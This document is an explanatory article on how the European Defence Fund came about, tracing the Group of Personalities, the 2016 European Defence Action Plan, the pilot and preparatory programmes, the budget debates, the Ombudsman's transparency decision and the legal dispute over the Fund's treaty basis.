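# Origins of the European Defence Fund: the Group of Personalities, the 2016 Action Plan and the trial programmes

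## What the Fund is and what came before it

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is a European Union programme that gives grants to companies and research institutes from different countries to develop military technology together. It runs from 2021 to 2027, the period of the EU's current long-term budget (the multiannual financial framework). The Fund has about €8 billion, with €2.7 billion for research and €5.3 billion for development. Research grants can cover all of a project's eligible costs. Development grants cover 20% to 80%, depending on the stage, and governments or the companies pay the rest. The Fund does not pay for the production of weapons. By 2025 it had supported 162 projects with 1,366 participants, according to Sebastian Clapp's briefing for members of the European Parliament, *The interim evaluation of the European Defence Fund*. Thales, a French electronics and arms company,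 takes part in 85 of the projects.

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) reserved the Fund's money for bodies based in the EU or in an associated country, meaning a non-member that has joined the programme. Norway has taken part from early on, and an amendment of December 2025 opened the Fund to Ukraine. A company under foreign control can take part only if its host government guarantees that the owner cannot obstruct the work, see sensitive information or take the results abroad. Each project needs at least three participants from three countries.

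The Commission runs the Fund, but national governments help choose its subjects because their armed forces are the only customers for what the projects produce. Every year the Commission prepares a work programme, which sets out the topics and the money for each, and a programme committee of national representatives votes on it.

The figure of €8 billion is the original budget, rounded. The regulation now sets the budget at €9.453 billion, because in 2024 Parliament and the Council added €1.5 billion for the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, a scheme that directs EU money to critical technologies. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) gives a total of €7.3 billion. It includes the extra €1.5 billion but subtracts everything the Fund had given, or was due to give, to other programmes: €400 million for secure satellite communications, €260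 million for ammunition production, €10 million for joint purchasing and €1.5 billion for a European Defence Industry Programme that was then still a proposal. The two sums of €1.5 billion cancel out, so this total is €670 million below the original budget.

### Who paid for defence research before 2015

Until 2015 the EU budget had never paid for research with a specifically military purpose. Defence ministries paid for almost all of it, and they spent the money on government-backed laboratories and arms companies in their own countries. *European Defence Research* (2016), a report by the EU Institute for Security Studies, says that companies have no business case for risking their own money on technology that may take decades to enter service, because governments are the only buyers of major weapons and set the specifications. It adds that a ministry that funds research learns enough to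 judge what suppliers later offer it. The Institute wrote the report on behalf of the Group of Personalities, an advisory group that included the heads of arms companies and wanted an EU programme, so its recommendations call for more caution than its description of the existing system.

Governments that wanted to work together could use the European Defence Agency (EDA), the EU agency through which defence ministries plan and run joint projects. The agency drew up a shared list of missing military capabilities and matching research agendas, but each research project relied on funding from the governments that agreed to pay for it. Over ten years these projects received only €500 million, or about €50 million a year, while the member states together spent more than €2 billion a year on early-stage defence research. Governments also cooperated through direct agreements with each other or through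 NATO's science organisation.

The Union did have a large general research programme, Horizon 2020, worth €80 billion. The European Defence Agency's fact sheet *Preparatory Action (PA) on CSDP-related research* (October 2016) described it as restricted to civilian and dual-use work (dual-use technology has both civil and military applications). The defence researchers Daniel Fiott and Renaud Bellais, in *A 'Game Changer'?* (2016), wrote that the rules of Horizon 2020 and the EU's regional and small-business funds did not formally exclude defence projects, but that the money was still largely geared to civil ones. On either account, a consortium that wanted to design something purely for military use had no obvious EU fund to apply to.

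### The figures behind the case for change

The argument for an EU programme was mostly about spending on research and technology (R&T), which defence ministries treat as the early part of research and development (R&D). R&T covers basic research, applied research and demonstrating that a technology works. R&D includes all of that plus the later work, up to the point where spending on production starts. In 2013 the EDA's members, all the EU countries except Denmark, spent €7.5 billion on R&D, of which €2.1 billion was R&T.

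Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner for industry who convened the Group of Personalities, cited the two best-known figures in her preface to its report. Spending on defence research and technology (R&T) had fallen by 27.6% between 2006 and 2013, and less than 10% of it went to joint research, although governments had agreed on 20%. Both figures come from the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2013* (2015). Ministries reported €2.66 billion of R&T spending for 2006 and €2.09 billion for 2013, a drop of 21% in cash terms. The drop is 27.6% if the 2006 figure is converted to 2013 prices, which raises it to about €2.89 billion. Over the same period, total defence spending fell by about 15% in real terms and equipment purchases by only 5%. The data are fairly solid evidence that ministries cut research much more than their budgets as a whole.

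They are less solid on how large the cut was. In the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2006-2016* (2017), the R&T figure for 2013 is €2.24 billion, after ministries had revised their returns. That brings the real fall down to roughly 22%. The total also hides large differences between countries. Fiott and Bellais broke it down:

| Country | Change in defence R&T spending, 2006–2013 |
|---|---|
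| Sweden | −57% |
| Spain | −48% |
| United Kingdom | −44% |
| France | −1.3% |
| Germany | +4% |
| Italy | did not report |

Two of the three biggest spenders had barely changed how much they spent. The third was Britain, where part of the fall probably reflects the weaker pound, since the EDA counts in euros. Britain left the EU before the Fund began, so the Fund could not reverse the British cuts.

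The figure for joint research is the least reliable of the set. The EDA counted €203 million in 2013, or 9.7% of all R&T. However, *National Defence Data 2013 of the 27 EDA Member States* (Guzelytė, 2015) notes that Germany, Austria and Greece supplied no data on joint research. The EDA counted any spending not reported as joint as national, so any joint research that Germany paid for lowered the joint share. The share peaked at 18% in 2008, was about 14% in 2011 and fell to 10% in 2012, the first year with gaps in the returns. Some of that drop may be real, but the published data do not show how much, and the EDA conceded in 2017 that it had been unable to measure progress on this point since 2012. The Group's report includes the warning about missing data in a note under a chart, but its preface gives the figure without it.

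Calling the 20% "agreed" also overstates the commitment. Defence ministers approved it in November 2007 as a voluntary, collective benchmark with no deadline. Strictly, it covers only joint projects that are mainly European, and by that measure the 2013 share was 8%. The data from 2006 to 2011 are better evidence of the shortfall because the returns had no such gaps, and governments never got above 17% in those years.

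The Institute estimated that France, Germany and the UK provided roughly 85% of all R&T money. It saw this as an obstacle to cooperation, because a country with a small budget struggles to be an equal partner and tends to end up as a subcontractor for niche technologies. However, if three countries do nearly all the research, most of the wasteful duplication has to lie among them, and an agreement between the three might deal with it as well as an EU programme would.

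None of these figures measures how much ministries duplicated each other's research, or what they got for their money. The figures also don't show whether EU grants would add to national budgets or give finance ministries an excuse to cut them further. The Institute was aware of that risk and wanted a programme big enough to matter that would not lead governments to cut their own spending. Fiott and Bellais thought it was in many ways more pressing to persuade governments that defence research was worth paying for at all.

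R&T spending kept falling until 2016, when it reached a low of €1.6 billion, as the news service Science|Business reported in *European Defence Agency says four countries continue to fund vast majority*. It then began to climb, and the European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2024-2025* (2025) forecast €6 billion for 2025. The wider R&D total reached €17 billion that year, and the European Defence Agency (2026) expects €20 billion in 2026. R&D's share of defence spending, however, was 4.0% in 2025, the same as in 2013, according to the agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026).

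### From a line in a policy paper to a pilot project

The idea of spending EU money on military research entered official policy in July 2013, when the European Commission published *Towards a more competitive and efficient defence and security sector* (2013), the work of a task force it had set up in 2011. Most of the paper concerns market rules, technical standards and help for small firms in the arms industry. Near the end of a list of proposals, the Commission added that it was considering a "preparatory action" for research related to the Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP), the part of EU foreign policy that covers military and civilian missions abroad. Its reasons were falling budgets and fragmented markets. European defence R&D had shrunk by 14% between 2005 and 2010, the United States was spending seven times as much as all the member states together, and those states were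 placing more than 80% of their equipment investment at home.

Five months later, at the European Council of 19–20 December 2013, the heads of state and government turned that possibility into a commitment. They declared that a preparatory action "will be set up" and asked for synergies with national research programmes wherever possible. In that passage they did not specify the action's size or what should follow it. The European Commission promised the action again in June 2014 in *A new deal for European defence* (2014), a roadmap for carrying out the 2013 paper. EUbusiness (2014) reported that the action was meant to test whether an EU contribution to defence research added any value. In June 2015 the European Council described the action as paving the way for a possible future programme.

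Under the EU's budget rules, a preparatory action comes between a pilot project and a full programme. Normally the EU can spend money on a new policy only after Parliament and the Council have passed a law creating a programme, with objectives, eligibility rules and a budget. Pilot projects and preparatory actions are exceptions that let it experiment first. A pilot project is a small test of whether a type of spending is feasible and useful, and can draw on the annual budget for up to two years. A preparatory action can run for up to three years, has more money and is used to prepare the proposal for a permanent programme. The full programme then runs for the whole of a seven-year budget. For defence research, the pilot project had €1.5 million, the preparatory action €90 million and the eventual Fund about €8 billion.

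The pilot project came from the European Parliament, which secured the €1.5 million in the EU budgets for 2015 and 2016. In November 2015 the Commission signed an agreement that put the EDA in charge of it, and one aim was to find out whether the agency could manage EU funds. The EDA opened a call for proposals worth €1.4 million in March 2016 and received 21 bids, involving 83 participants from 20 countries. It chose three, two of which explicitly concerned unmanned systems:

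- Cranfield University in Britain led work on a swarm of different types of unmanned vehicles carrying sensors.
- The Netherlands Aerospace Centre led work on common standards for "detect and avoid" systems, which keep drones from colliding with other aircraft.
- Tekever, a Portuguese technology company, led work on finding one's way and tracking what is happening inside buildings during urban combat.

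The pilot drew seven bids for every grant, a sign of real interest, and the EDA had shown that it could run a competition with EU money. But the pilot's research came too late to guide the next decision. When the EDA announced the winners at the end of October 2016, the projects had not yet produced anything to evaluate, and the Commission had already proposed €90 million for the preparatory action. The EDA, which openly wanted to manage that money too, had already collected the member states' views on what to fund.

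### Timeline, 2013–2021

- **24 July 2013:** The European Commission raises the idea of a preparatory action on defence research.
- **19–20 December 2013:** The European Council endorses it.
- **24 June 2014:** The Commission includes it in its roadmap.
- **March 2015:** Commissioner Bieńkowska convenes the Group of Personalities.
- **November 2015:** The Commission hands the pilot project to the EDA.
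- **February 2016:** The Group of Personalities reports.
- **October 2016:** The EDA names the three winners of the pilot project.
- **30 November 2016:** The Commission proposes a European Defence Fund in its European Defence Action Plan.
- **June 2017:** The Commission launches the Fund.
- **2017–2019:** The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) tries out the research side with €90 million.
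- **2018:** The Commission proposes €13 billion for the full Fund.
- **2019–2020:** The European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) tries out the development side with €500 million.
- **29 April 2021:** Parliament and the Council adopt the EDF regulation, which covers the period from 1 January 2021 and repeals the EDIDP's own regulation.

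## The Group of Personalities and the dispute over its influence

Commissioner Bieńkowska convened the Group of Personalities in March 2015 to advise her on the preparatory action that EU leaders had promised. Its terms of reference covered the preparatory action and a possible programme after 2020, including how to manage and fund them. They did not cover whether the EU should pay for military research at all, so a report in favour was close to certain.

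### Members and working methods

Bieńkowska chaired the Group, which had sixteen members:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Heads of arms companies | Tom Enders (Airbus), Ian King (BAE Systems), Mauro Moretti (Finmeccanica, now Leonardo), Fernando Abril-Martorell (Indra), Antoine Bouvier (MBDA), Håkan Buskhe (Saab) |
| Aerospace supplier | Arndt Schoenemann, managing director of Liebherr-Aerospace Lindenberg and chairman of the supply chain and small-business group in the industry association ASD |
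| Heads of research bodies | Paul de Krom (TNO, Netherlands), Reimund Neugebauer (Fraunhofer, Germany) |
| Serving politicians | Federica Mogherini (the EU's foreign policy chief), Michael Gahler (European Parliament), Elisabeth Guigou (French National Assembly), Bogdan Klich (Polish Senate) |
| Policy experts and former officials | Carl Bildt (former Swedish prime minister), Teija Tiilikainen (Finnish Institute of International Affairs), Nick Witney (former chief executive of the EDA) |

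ASD, the AeroSpace and Defence Industries Association of Europe, is the arms industry's main lobby organisation in Brussels. According to the European Defence Agency's *High-level Group of Personalities on defence research issues statement* (2015), the agency's chief executive, Jorge Domecq, represented Mogherini in the Group. The agency, which hoped to manage the new money, therefore also had a voice in the Group.

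According to the European Commission's *Comments of the Commission on a request for information*, written in 2017, the Group met three times. The first two meetings were on 30 March and 17 November 2015. The Group handed over its report at the third, on 23 February 2016, and then ceased to exist, so members had only two sessions in which to shape the text.

Most of the work happened between the meetings. Each member nominated a "sherpa", the diplomatic term for an assistant who prepares a leader's negotiations. The sherpas worked with officials from DG GROW, the Commission's industry department, which acted as secretariat. The EU Institute for Security Studies drafted the report as rapporteur, and the sherpas and officials proposed changes until they agreed. DG GROW therefore helped to write the advice it had sought on its own plans. In the acknowledgements, the Institute's director thanked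 six DG GROW officials for their help, and two of them also appear in the list of sherpas.

The Group also issued a statement before it had finished its work. In June 2015, a week before a European Council meeting, it asked for the trial to have "preferably up to the maximum budget allowed by the legal framework".

### What the Group recommended

The Group asked for €75–100 million for the trial. It argued that the trial had to test how the programme would work, the funding rules and different kinds of project, from small studies of new ideas to a few demonstrators, which show a technology working in practice. It also wanted the Commission to earmark the money for all three years at the start, because defence projects take a long time. The Commission later proposed €90 million, which was within the Group's range.

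The Group wanted at least €3.5 billion for 2021–2027. The report gives only this total, which averages €500 million a year. It argued that the three member states with the largest defence research budgets each spent more than €500 million a year, that advanced weapons are expensive to develop, and that the programme had to be big enough "to be credible and make a substantial difference". At €500 million a year, the EU would have come close to the largest national funders and spent about two and a half times what governments reported for joint research in 2013. The Group did not list or cost the projects it had in mind, but in effect chose a sum too large for governments to ignore.

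The Group proposed more generous funding than Horizon 2020, the EU's general research programme, which paid 70–100% of a project's direct costs plus 25% for overheads. It wanted all direct costs covered, plus more than 25%, so a project with direct costs of €1 million would receive over €1.25 million. It reasoned that companies have little business case for paying a share, and that governments elsewhere in the world normally pay close to the full cost. However, a company or ministry with no money in a project has less reason to care whether it leads anywhere. The Group partly recognised this, and suggested that member states might contribute money or test facilities, especially in the later programme, to strengthen their commitment to using the results.

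Companies would also own what they invented with the grants and keep control of the know-how they already had. The Group feared that large firms would otherwise not take part, since much of their competitive advantage lies in knowledge they have built up over many years. In return, companies would have to give the EU and its member states a summary of the results, the possible military uses and their plans for exploiting them. The Group called this balanced, although governments would have received only a summary of research that was paid for entirely with public money.

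Only organisations based in the EU or Norway could take part, because the aim was to preserve Europe's own arms industry and its freedom to act without permission from others. Norway was included because it already took part in much of Europe's joint defence research. The Group did not want to exclude every foreign-owned company. It thought that requiring European shareholders would be unrealistic in a global market, and that requiring a European headquarters would shut out important subsidiaries. It preferred to consider whether a company had real facilities in Europe, could protect secrets and could keep control of the technology there.

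National representatives would vote on the work programme in a programme committee, which the Commission would chair without a vote. The EDA would run the competitions, using evaluators put forward by defence ministries. Industry would sit on a Defence Advisory Group, which would suggest ideas for the work programme. The Group also proposed a permanent successor to itself, a European Defence Advisory Board, with direct access to the highest level of the EU institutions. The board would advise on the Commission's forthcoming Action Plan and on the future programme's rules and research agenda. The Group argued that the various defence initiatives needed to fit together and that somebody should explain the defence sector's needs during the negotiations on the next long-term budget.

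The Group's advice was mainly about money and rules, and its report has much less on what to research. The terms of reference called for around five research areas, but in its chapter on the trial the Group pointed to the 16 priorities in an existing EDA plan, including autonomous systems and cyber-defence, and left the choice to the work programme.

### The case against the Group

The main critics were the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), its Belgian member Vredesactie, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels. They objected that companies had advised on the amount and terms of funding they could themselves receive.

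The critics' best-known figure is that nine of the Group's sixteen members came from the arms sector. Akkerman, Brunet and colleagues (2022) reached it in *Fanning the flames* by counting the six heads of arms companies, the heads of TNO and Fraunhofer, and Schoenemann, whom they listed as the representative of ASD. They described TNO and Fraunhofer as "arms research institutes", which is too narrow because both do a great deal of civil research. Without those two, the count is seven, just under half. But nine members had employers that could apply for the grants, so nine is the right number for assessing conflicts of interest.

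Corporate Europe Observatory also looked beyond the Group, reporting in 2017 that DG GROW, the Commission's industry department, had held 37 meetings with the arms industry about the preparatory action between 2013 and 2016. At about nine meetings a year, the industry had regular access, but the count does not establish what the companies asked for or whether they got it. An industry department would also be expected to talk to the firms it wants to take part. The more serious charge is that critics of the programme had no comparable access. Drawing on documents obtained by Vredesactie, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that neither civil society nor the European Parliament had any substantive input.

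This is an overstatement about the Parliament. Its members had secured the money for the pilot project, one of them sat in the Group, and in October 2016 they voted for the trial's funding. The claim is more convincing about civil society, because the Group had two members from foreign policy think tanks, Tiilikainen and Witney, but nobody from a peace or arms-control organisation.

Akkerman and colleagues found a further link between the Group and the Parliament in Klaus Thoma, a former director of a Fraunhofer institute who was Neugebauer's sherpa. While he was helping to prepare the Group's report, the Parliament hired him as an independent expert to study whether the EU needed a defence research programme. Akkerman and colleagues say that supporters of the programme then used his study to win over other members of the Parliament. They also accuse the Commission of copying wording from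 the Group's report into its proposal for the Fund, but their account of the Group quotes no examples.

The Commission had already used this method in 2003, when it set up a Group of Personalities on security research. That group brought together two commissioners, four members of the European Parliament, industrialists and security experts, according to *Group of Personalities discusses a security research strategy for Europe*, a report from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. The Commission proposed a €65 million preparatory action at the time, and a permanent security research programme followed. Statewatch's *EU Commission promises transparency for all groups influencing EU policy* (2019) describes the defence programme as essentially a repeat of that process. Officials therefore probably knew from experience that a prominent advisory group and a small trial could prepare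 the way for a large programme.

### How the Commission and the Group's defenders replied

One reply is that industry could not decide anything, because governments are the only buyers of major weapons and, under the Group's own plan, their representatives would approve the work programme. This is a good answer to the claim that companies could award themselves grants, but it is less convincing on the size of the budget and the terms of the grants. The Group advised on both, and they would be set before the programme committee began its work.

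Governments are not entirely detached customers either. The Group itself warned that countries tend to protect their own arms industries. Transparency International's *Defence Industry Influence on European Policy Agendas* (2021), a study of Germany and Italy, explains that a government is both the main customer and the main regulator of its arms companies and depends on them to defend the country, so the two roles easily blur. The study also treats a conflict of interest as a warning that improper conduct could happen, not as proof that it did, which is a fair standard for judging the Group's members. The critics' evidence does not show that any member broke a rule.

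The Commission told the Ombudsman that the Group had given political and strategic advice, whereas ordinary expert groups give technical advice. It also pointed out that the Group had dissolved in February 2016, nine months before the Action Plan appeared, and so "was not a consulting body" for the plan. The timing is correct but proves little, because officials could still use the report after the Group dissolved. The Commission admitted in the same paper that it had used the recommendations as a source for the Action Plan, particularly in outlining the Fund's research programme.

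### The Ombudsman's decision

A disagreement over documents brought the dispute to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In April 2016 Laëtitia Sédou, who works for ENAAT, asked the Commission for the Group's papers in *Group of Personalities on the Preparatory Action for CSDP-related research* (Sédou, 2016). She received the minutes of the first two meetings, with part of a paragraph missing from the second set. She then asked for the sherpas' minutes and discussion papers and for drafts of the report, but the Commission refused, saying it needed to make decisions free of external pressure. Sédou disputed this in her appeal, arguing that most of the Group's members represented outside interests themselves.

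ENAAT also wanted the Commission to add the Group to its public register of expert groups. The Commission has to publish registered groups' agendas, minutes and members' submissions, and normally chooses their members through an open call. It took six months to answer ENAAT's letter, then briefly refused. ENAAT complained to the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, in May 2017, and she closed the case on 19 September 2018. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 811/2017/EA on the transparency of "advisory bodies"* (2018) sets out her reasoning.

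O'Reilly began with the Group's membership. The Commission argued that expert groups work at a technical or administrative level, whereas the Group had five members with political mandates. O'Reilly accepted only four, because Bildt no longer held office. She then compared the four with the types of member the rules allow. Experts appointed in a personal capacity normally answer a public call, which a commissioner or a member of parliament is unlikely to do. People who represent national authorities or EU bodies must be civil servants or public employees. Expert groups also exist to inform decision-makers, so it makes little sense to include decision-makers in them. She concluded that the Group could hardly count as an expert group.

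However, she largely sided with ENAAT on the Group's role. She considered its proposal for at least €3.5 billion arguably more specific than general strategic advice, and the Group had also made recommendations on the trial's scope, management and rules. Because the Group had advised on a policy initiative as an expert group does, she concluded that it and the sherpas should have been about as transparent as one. Otherwise the Commission could avoid its own rules by adding a single politician to any advisory body, which, she wrote, "defies common sense". She thought openness about the choice of the non-political members was especially important because their companies could apply for the money, and some had since received it.

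O'Reilly nevertheless found no maladministration. The Commission had been entitled to leave the Group off the register, and she "stops short" of finding maladministration in the lack of transparency as well. The decision gives no separate reason for this second conclusion, but it is probably that the publication rules applied to registered expert groups, and she had accepted that the Group was not one. A finding of maladministration would have allowed her to make a formal recommendation and, if the Commission rejected it, to take the case to the Parliament in a special report. Instead, she suggested that the Commission now publish the Group's agendas, minutes and submissions, apart from anything covered by the usual exceptions for secrecy, and apply similar rules to any future group of this kind.

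The Commission accepted both five months later. Its *Comments of the Commission on the decision of the European Ombudsman* promised that it "will publish" the papers, but listed defence, commercial interests and the Commission's own decision-making among the possible grounds for withholding some. Sédou called the promise "too little too late", since the EU had already agreed the funding. It is unclear whether the Commission kept it. The European Ombudsman's follow-up report that December, *Putting it Right?* (2019), recorded only that the Commission had "agreed to publish" the documents. The minutes of the first two meetings had been public since 2016, thanks to Sédou's request, but there is no clear public record of the rest.

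How the members were chosen also remains unclear. In January 2019 Bram Vranken, on behalf of Vredesactie, sent the Commission a request titled *Setting up of the Group of Personalities on Defence Research*, asking for any documents on the selection criteria and on who had been approached. According to the website that hosts the request, the Commission did not have the information.

### The path of the €500 million figure

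The Group's budget figure of €3.5 billion, or €500 million a year, is its clearest trace in later policy. The figure appeared in the Group's report in February 2016, in a European Parliament report on a "European Defence Union" on 31 October and in the Action Plan on 30 November. The European Ombudsman used this sequence as evidence of the Group's role, and the European Commission repeated the sequence in its reply without disputing it.

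The same sum appeared three times in nine months, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Group had not derived it from a costing that others might have repeated, and the Commission had acknowledged using the report for this part of the plan. The Parliament's support does not independently confirm the figure either, because Gahler, a member of the Group, also sat on the Parliament's foreign affairs committee and was his party group's spokesman on security and defence.

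It is harder to say who suggested the €3.5 billion figure. Company representatives, politicians' assistants, think-tank researchers and Commission officials wrote the Group's report together. One of the companies may have suggested the figure, or an official may have done so to get outside backing for a sum the department already had in mind. The sequence is good evidence that the Group's report influenced the Action Plan, but much weaker evidence that the arms companies in the Group set the budget.

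The €3.5 billion figure covered only research, whereas about two-thirds of the eventual Fund went to development, for which the Group had proposed no sum. Governments and the Parliament did not treat the figure as binding, and finally agreed a research budget of €2.7 billion, €800 million less than the Group's minimum. The sherpas' drafts and the members' submissions could show who first proposed the €3.5 billion, but they are among the papers the Commission refused to release in 2016.

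## The 2016 Action Plan and the 2017 launch

The Group of Personalities had asked for a research programme. On 30 November 2016 the Commission proposed something much larger, a fund that would also help governments develop and buy equipment together. The European Commission's *European Defence Action Plan* (2016) had three parts:

- **A European Defence Fund** for joint research and joint equipment projects.
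- **More investment in the arms industry's suppliers**, many of them small firms. The Commission wanted the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, to adapt its lending criteria for defence, and it encouraged regions to spend EU development money on defence suppliers.
- **A more open market for defence equipment.** Two EU laws of 2009 already covered military procurement and the movement of defence goods between member states. The Commission chose to enforce them better and left the texts alone.

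The second and third parts mostly extended existing policy. The Fund was new, and Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker had announced it only that September, in his annual State of the Union speech.

### The two windows

The Commission divided the Fund into two "windows", each with its own legal form and source of money.

| | Research window | Capability window |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Joint research on defence technology | Joint development and purchase of equipment |
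| Size | €90 million for 2017–2019, then about €500 million a year | About €5 billion a year |
| Who pays | The EU budget | The governments in each project, with some EU money where the treaties allow it |
| Who decides | The Commission drafts the programme and national representatives vote on it | The governments in each project, within common rules |
| Who owns the results | Unsettled: the Commission promised rules on intellectual property | The governments, which would also operate the equipment |

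The capability window was more like a buyers' club than an EU programme. A common "umbrella structure", open to every member state, would provide standard rules and administrative support. Governments would form groups for particular projects and pay only into the projects they joined. In its press release, the European Commission (2016) gave the examples of investing jointly in drone technology and buying helicopters in bulk. The EU budget might help fund prototypes, feasibility studies, test facilities and administration. A Coordination Board of governments, EU bodies and, "as appropriate", industry would keep the two windows consistent with each other.

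### How the Commission arrived at €5 billion

The Commission compared the €5 billion with what governments already spent, but did not cost any projects to reach the figure. The sum was 2.5% of total defence spending, which was about €200 billion a year. It was also 14% of national spending on military equipment and technology, which implies that this spending was roughly €36 billion.

The third comparison was with the European Defence Agency members' agreed target of making 35% of their equipment purchases jointly. Between 2010 and 2014 they averaged 19.6%, or €7.56 billion a year. Those figures imply total equipment spending of about €38.6 billion a year. 35% of that is €13.5 billion, about €5.9 billion more than they spent jointly. The European Commission put the gap at €5.84 billion, and rounding probably explains the difference. It wrote that €5 billion would "fill the gap", but that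 would have raised the joint share to only about 33%, and only if governments moved the money out of purely national purchases. If they used the window for projects they already planned to carry out jointly, the share would not have risen.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. Six months later, the European Commission's *Launching the European Defence Fund* (2017) put the joint share at 22.1% and valued the European part, nine-tenths of joint spending, at €5.1 billion. Those figures imply equipment purchases of only about €26 billion a year and a shortfall of a little over €3 billion. The two papers may use different years or definitions. The Commission had called €5 billion a first estimate and promised a study in 2017 to refine it, but its June paper repeated the €5 billion estimate without reporting any result from the study.

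### Joint debt and the deficit rules

Governments plan their budgets on different cycles, so one partner's money is often missing when a joint project needs it. In 2016 the Commission proposed that a project, or the umbrella structure above it, could issue debt to cover the early costs. Governments would back the debt either by promising future payments to the project or by providing guarantees or paid-in capital. The Commission ruled out liability between projects, so a country that had joined only a drone project would not be liable for a helicopter project's debt.

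The Commission also offered an incentive under the Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's rules on national deficits and debt. Governments with weak finances have to improve their underlying budget balance by a certain amount. The Commission promised to treat both guarantees and capital paid into the capability window as "one-off" and leave them out of that calculation. The benefit was limited because a one-off payment still adds to a country's actual deficit.

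By June 2017 the Commission had scaled back both ideas. Instead of the umbrella structure, it offered governments an optional "Financial Toolbox" of standard templates for pooling money, sharing development costs, issuing project bonds and leasing equipment, with a team of officials to give advice. It said only that it would explore a permanent financial structure, and it repeated the deficit promise in a footnote to that passage. The Fund that governments eventually adopted gives grants and does not take capital contributions from them, so the promise does not apply to it.

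Joint borrowing for defence began in 2025, in a different form. Under a scheme called SAFE, the EU itself issues bonds and lends governments up to €150 billion for military investment, as Romano reported in *Non-binding opinion*.

### The launch of June 2017

On 7 June 2017 the Commission announced the launch of the Fund, although the Fund would not become law for almost four years. The research trial did start that day, when the Commission published the first calls for proposals, mainly for unmanned systems at sea and for soldiers' equipment and protection. The Commission also sent Parliament and the Council its proposal for the EDIDP, the trial of development grants, with €245 million for 2019 and €255 million for 2020. It listed artificial intelligence and robotics among the civilian technologies that the EDIDP might bring into defence.

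The headline figure was €5.5 billion a year after 2020. *Defending Europe*, a factsheet from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, divides this into €500 million for research and €1 billion for development from the EU, and €4 billion from national budgets. The EU's contribution was therefore €1.5 billion, or 27% of the total.

The European Commission (2017) explained the remaining €4 billion as an "expected multiplying effect of 5". This figure follows from the funding rule, because if the EU pays at most 20% of a project, the project must cost at least five times the EU's contribution. The multiplier does not show whether governments would spend more than they had already planned, and they had not committed to the €4 billion. It also leaves out the Commission's own proposal to pay 30% of the cost of PESCO projects, which groups of willing member states run under a treaty framework. At that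 rate, €1 billion from the EU would go with only €2.3 billion of national money.

The meaning of the €5 billion figure had also changed. In 2016 it covered developing and buying equipment, mostly with pooled national money. The June 2017 paper kept that definition as a medium-term aim, but the press release used the same figure for investment in development alone. EU grants would stop at the prototype and testing stage. Beyond that, the Commission could only require companies to show that governments meant to finance the remaining development together and buy the product in a coordinated way.

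### From €13 billion to €8 billion

In June 2018 the European Commission (2018) proposed €13 billion for the full Fund in 2021–2027. By then the windows had become two kinds of grant within a single programme. The plans of 2017, added up over seven years, give a baseline for comparison:

| | Research | Development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plans, over seven years | €3.5 billion | €7.0 billion | €10.5 billion |
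| 2018 proposal | €4.1 billion | €8.9 billion | €13.0 billion |
| Adopted in 2021 | €2.7 billion | €5.3 billion | €8.0 billion |

The Parliament approved the Fund on 18 April 2019 by 328 votes to 231, as Haroche (2019) noted in *EU defence policy is becoming increasingly supranational*. Its funding depended on separate talks about the EU's long-term budget. Finland, which chaired the Council in late 2019, suggested about €6 billion, while France wanted at least €10 billion. Some governments expected to get less out of the Fund than they paid in, and others wanted a smaller EU budget altogether. The pandemic then added to the pressure for cuts. The final sum was 39% below the Commission's proposal and 24% below its 2017 plans.

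### The legal dispute

Under Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU budget pays for the common foreign and security policy, except for "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications". Governments have to pay for those operations themselves. The Commission therefore based the EDIDP on Article 173 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which covers the competitiveness of industry. It based the full Fund on Article 173 together with Article 182 and related articles on research.

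This choice also decided who would have power over the Fund. In foreign and defence policy, governments normally act unanimously and the Parliament has little say. Under Article 173, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments adopt it. Many defence officials had never worked this way. *The European Defence Fund* (Haroche, 2018) reports that some of them asked at early meetings on the EDIDP when the Commission's staff would leave the room.

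The first objections came from the Commission's own Legal Service, which thought that the treaty's drafters had chosen the broadest possible wording for the ban and that the Commission had to respect it strictly. The industry department, DG GROW, replied that arms companies create jobs and value like any others. DG GROW prevailed, but its argument was awkward to defend in public because the Commission was also presenting the Fund as a strategic project to make Europe less dependent on others. Social Democrat and Left members of the Parliament pointed out the contradiction. One Commission official told Haroche, "The legal framework is just a framework. It is not the objective."

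That remark supports the argument of Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor at Bremen who wrote an opinion for the Left group in the Parliament. The EU's Court of Justice tests a law's legal basis against the law's aim and content. In *Legal Issues Relating to the Establishment of a European Defence Fund (EDF)*, Fischer-Lescano (2018) found strong signs that the Fund's real aim was defence. He pointed to its name, the requirement that projects serve the EU's security and defence interests, and the Commission's own explanation, which treated new technology as a means to "strategic autonomy". He argued that if defence is the aim, Article 41(2) bars the money, because grants for weapons research plainly have "defence implications".

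He thought the Fund lacked a valid legal basis even if its aim was industrial. Article 45 TEU already tasks the European Defence Agency with supporting defence research and strengthening the defence industry, and a specific treaty rule normally takes precedence over a general one. The Commission also could not rely on both treaties at once, because one requires unanimity and the other does not. The Left group, GUE/NGL, which opposed the Fund on political grounds as well, called the industrial label a "trick".

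The Commission replied that the Fund makes the defence industry more competitive by paying for research and development, so its aim and content match the articles on industry and research. The Council of the European Union kept the same articles in its version of the text, *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund* (2018). *Strategic Autonomy in Military Production*, a law article from 2023, also supports the Commission's position, concluding that the TFEU gives the EU a separate power to support the competitiveness of the defence industry, even though that power serves military goals which governments set elsewhere.

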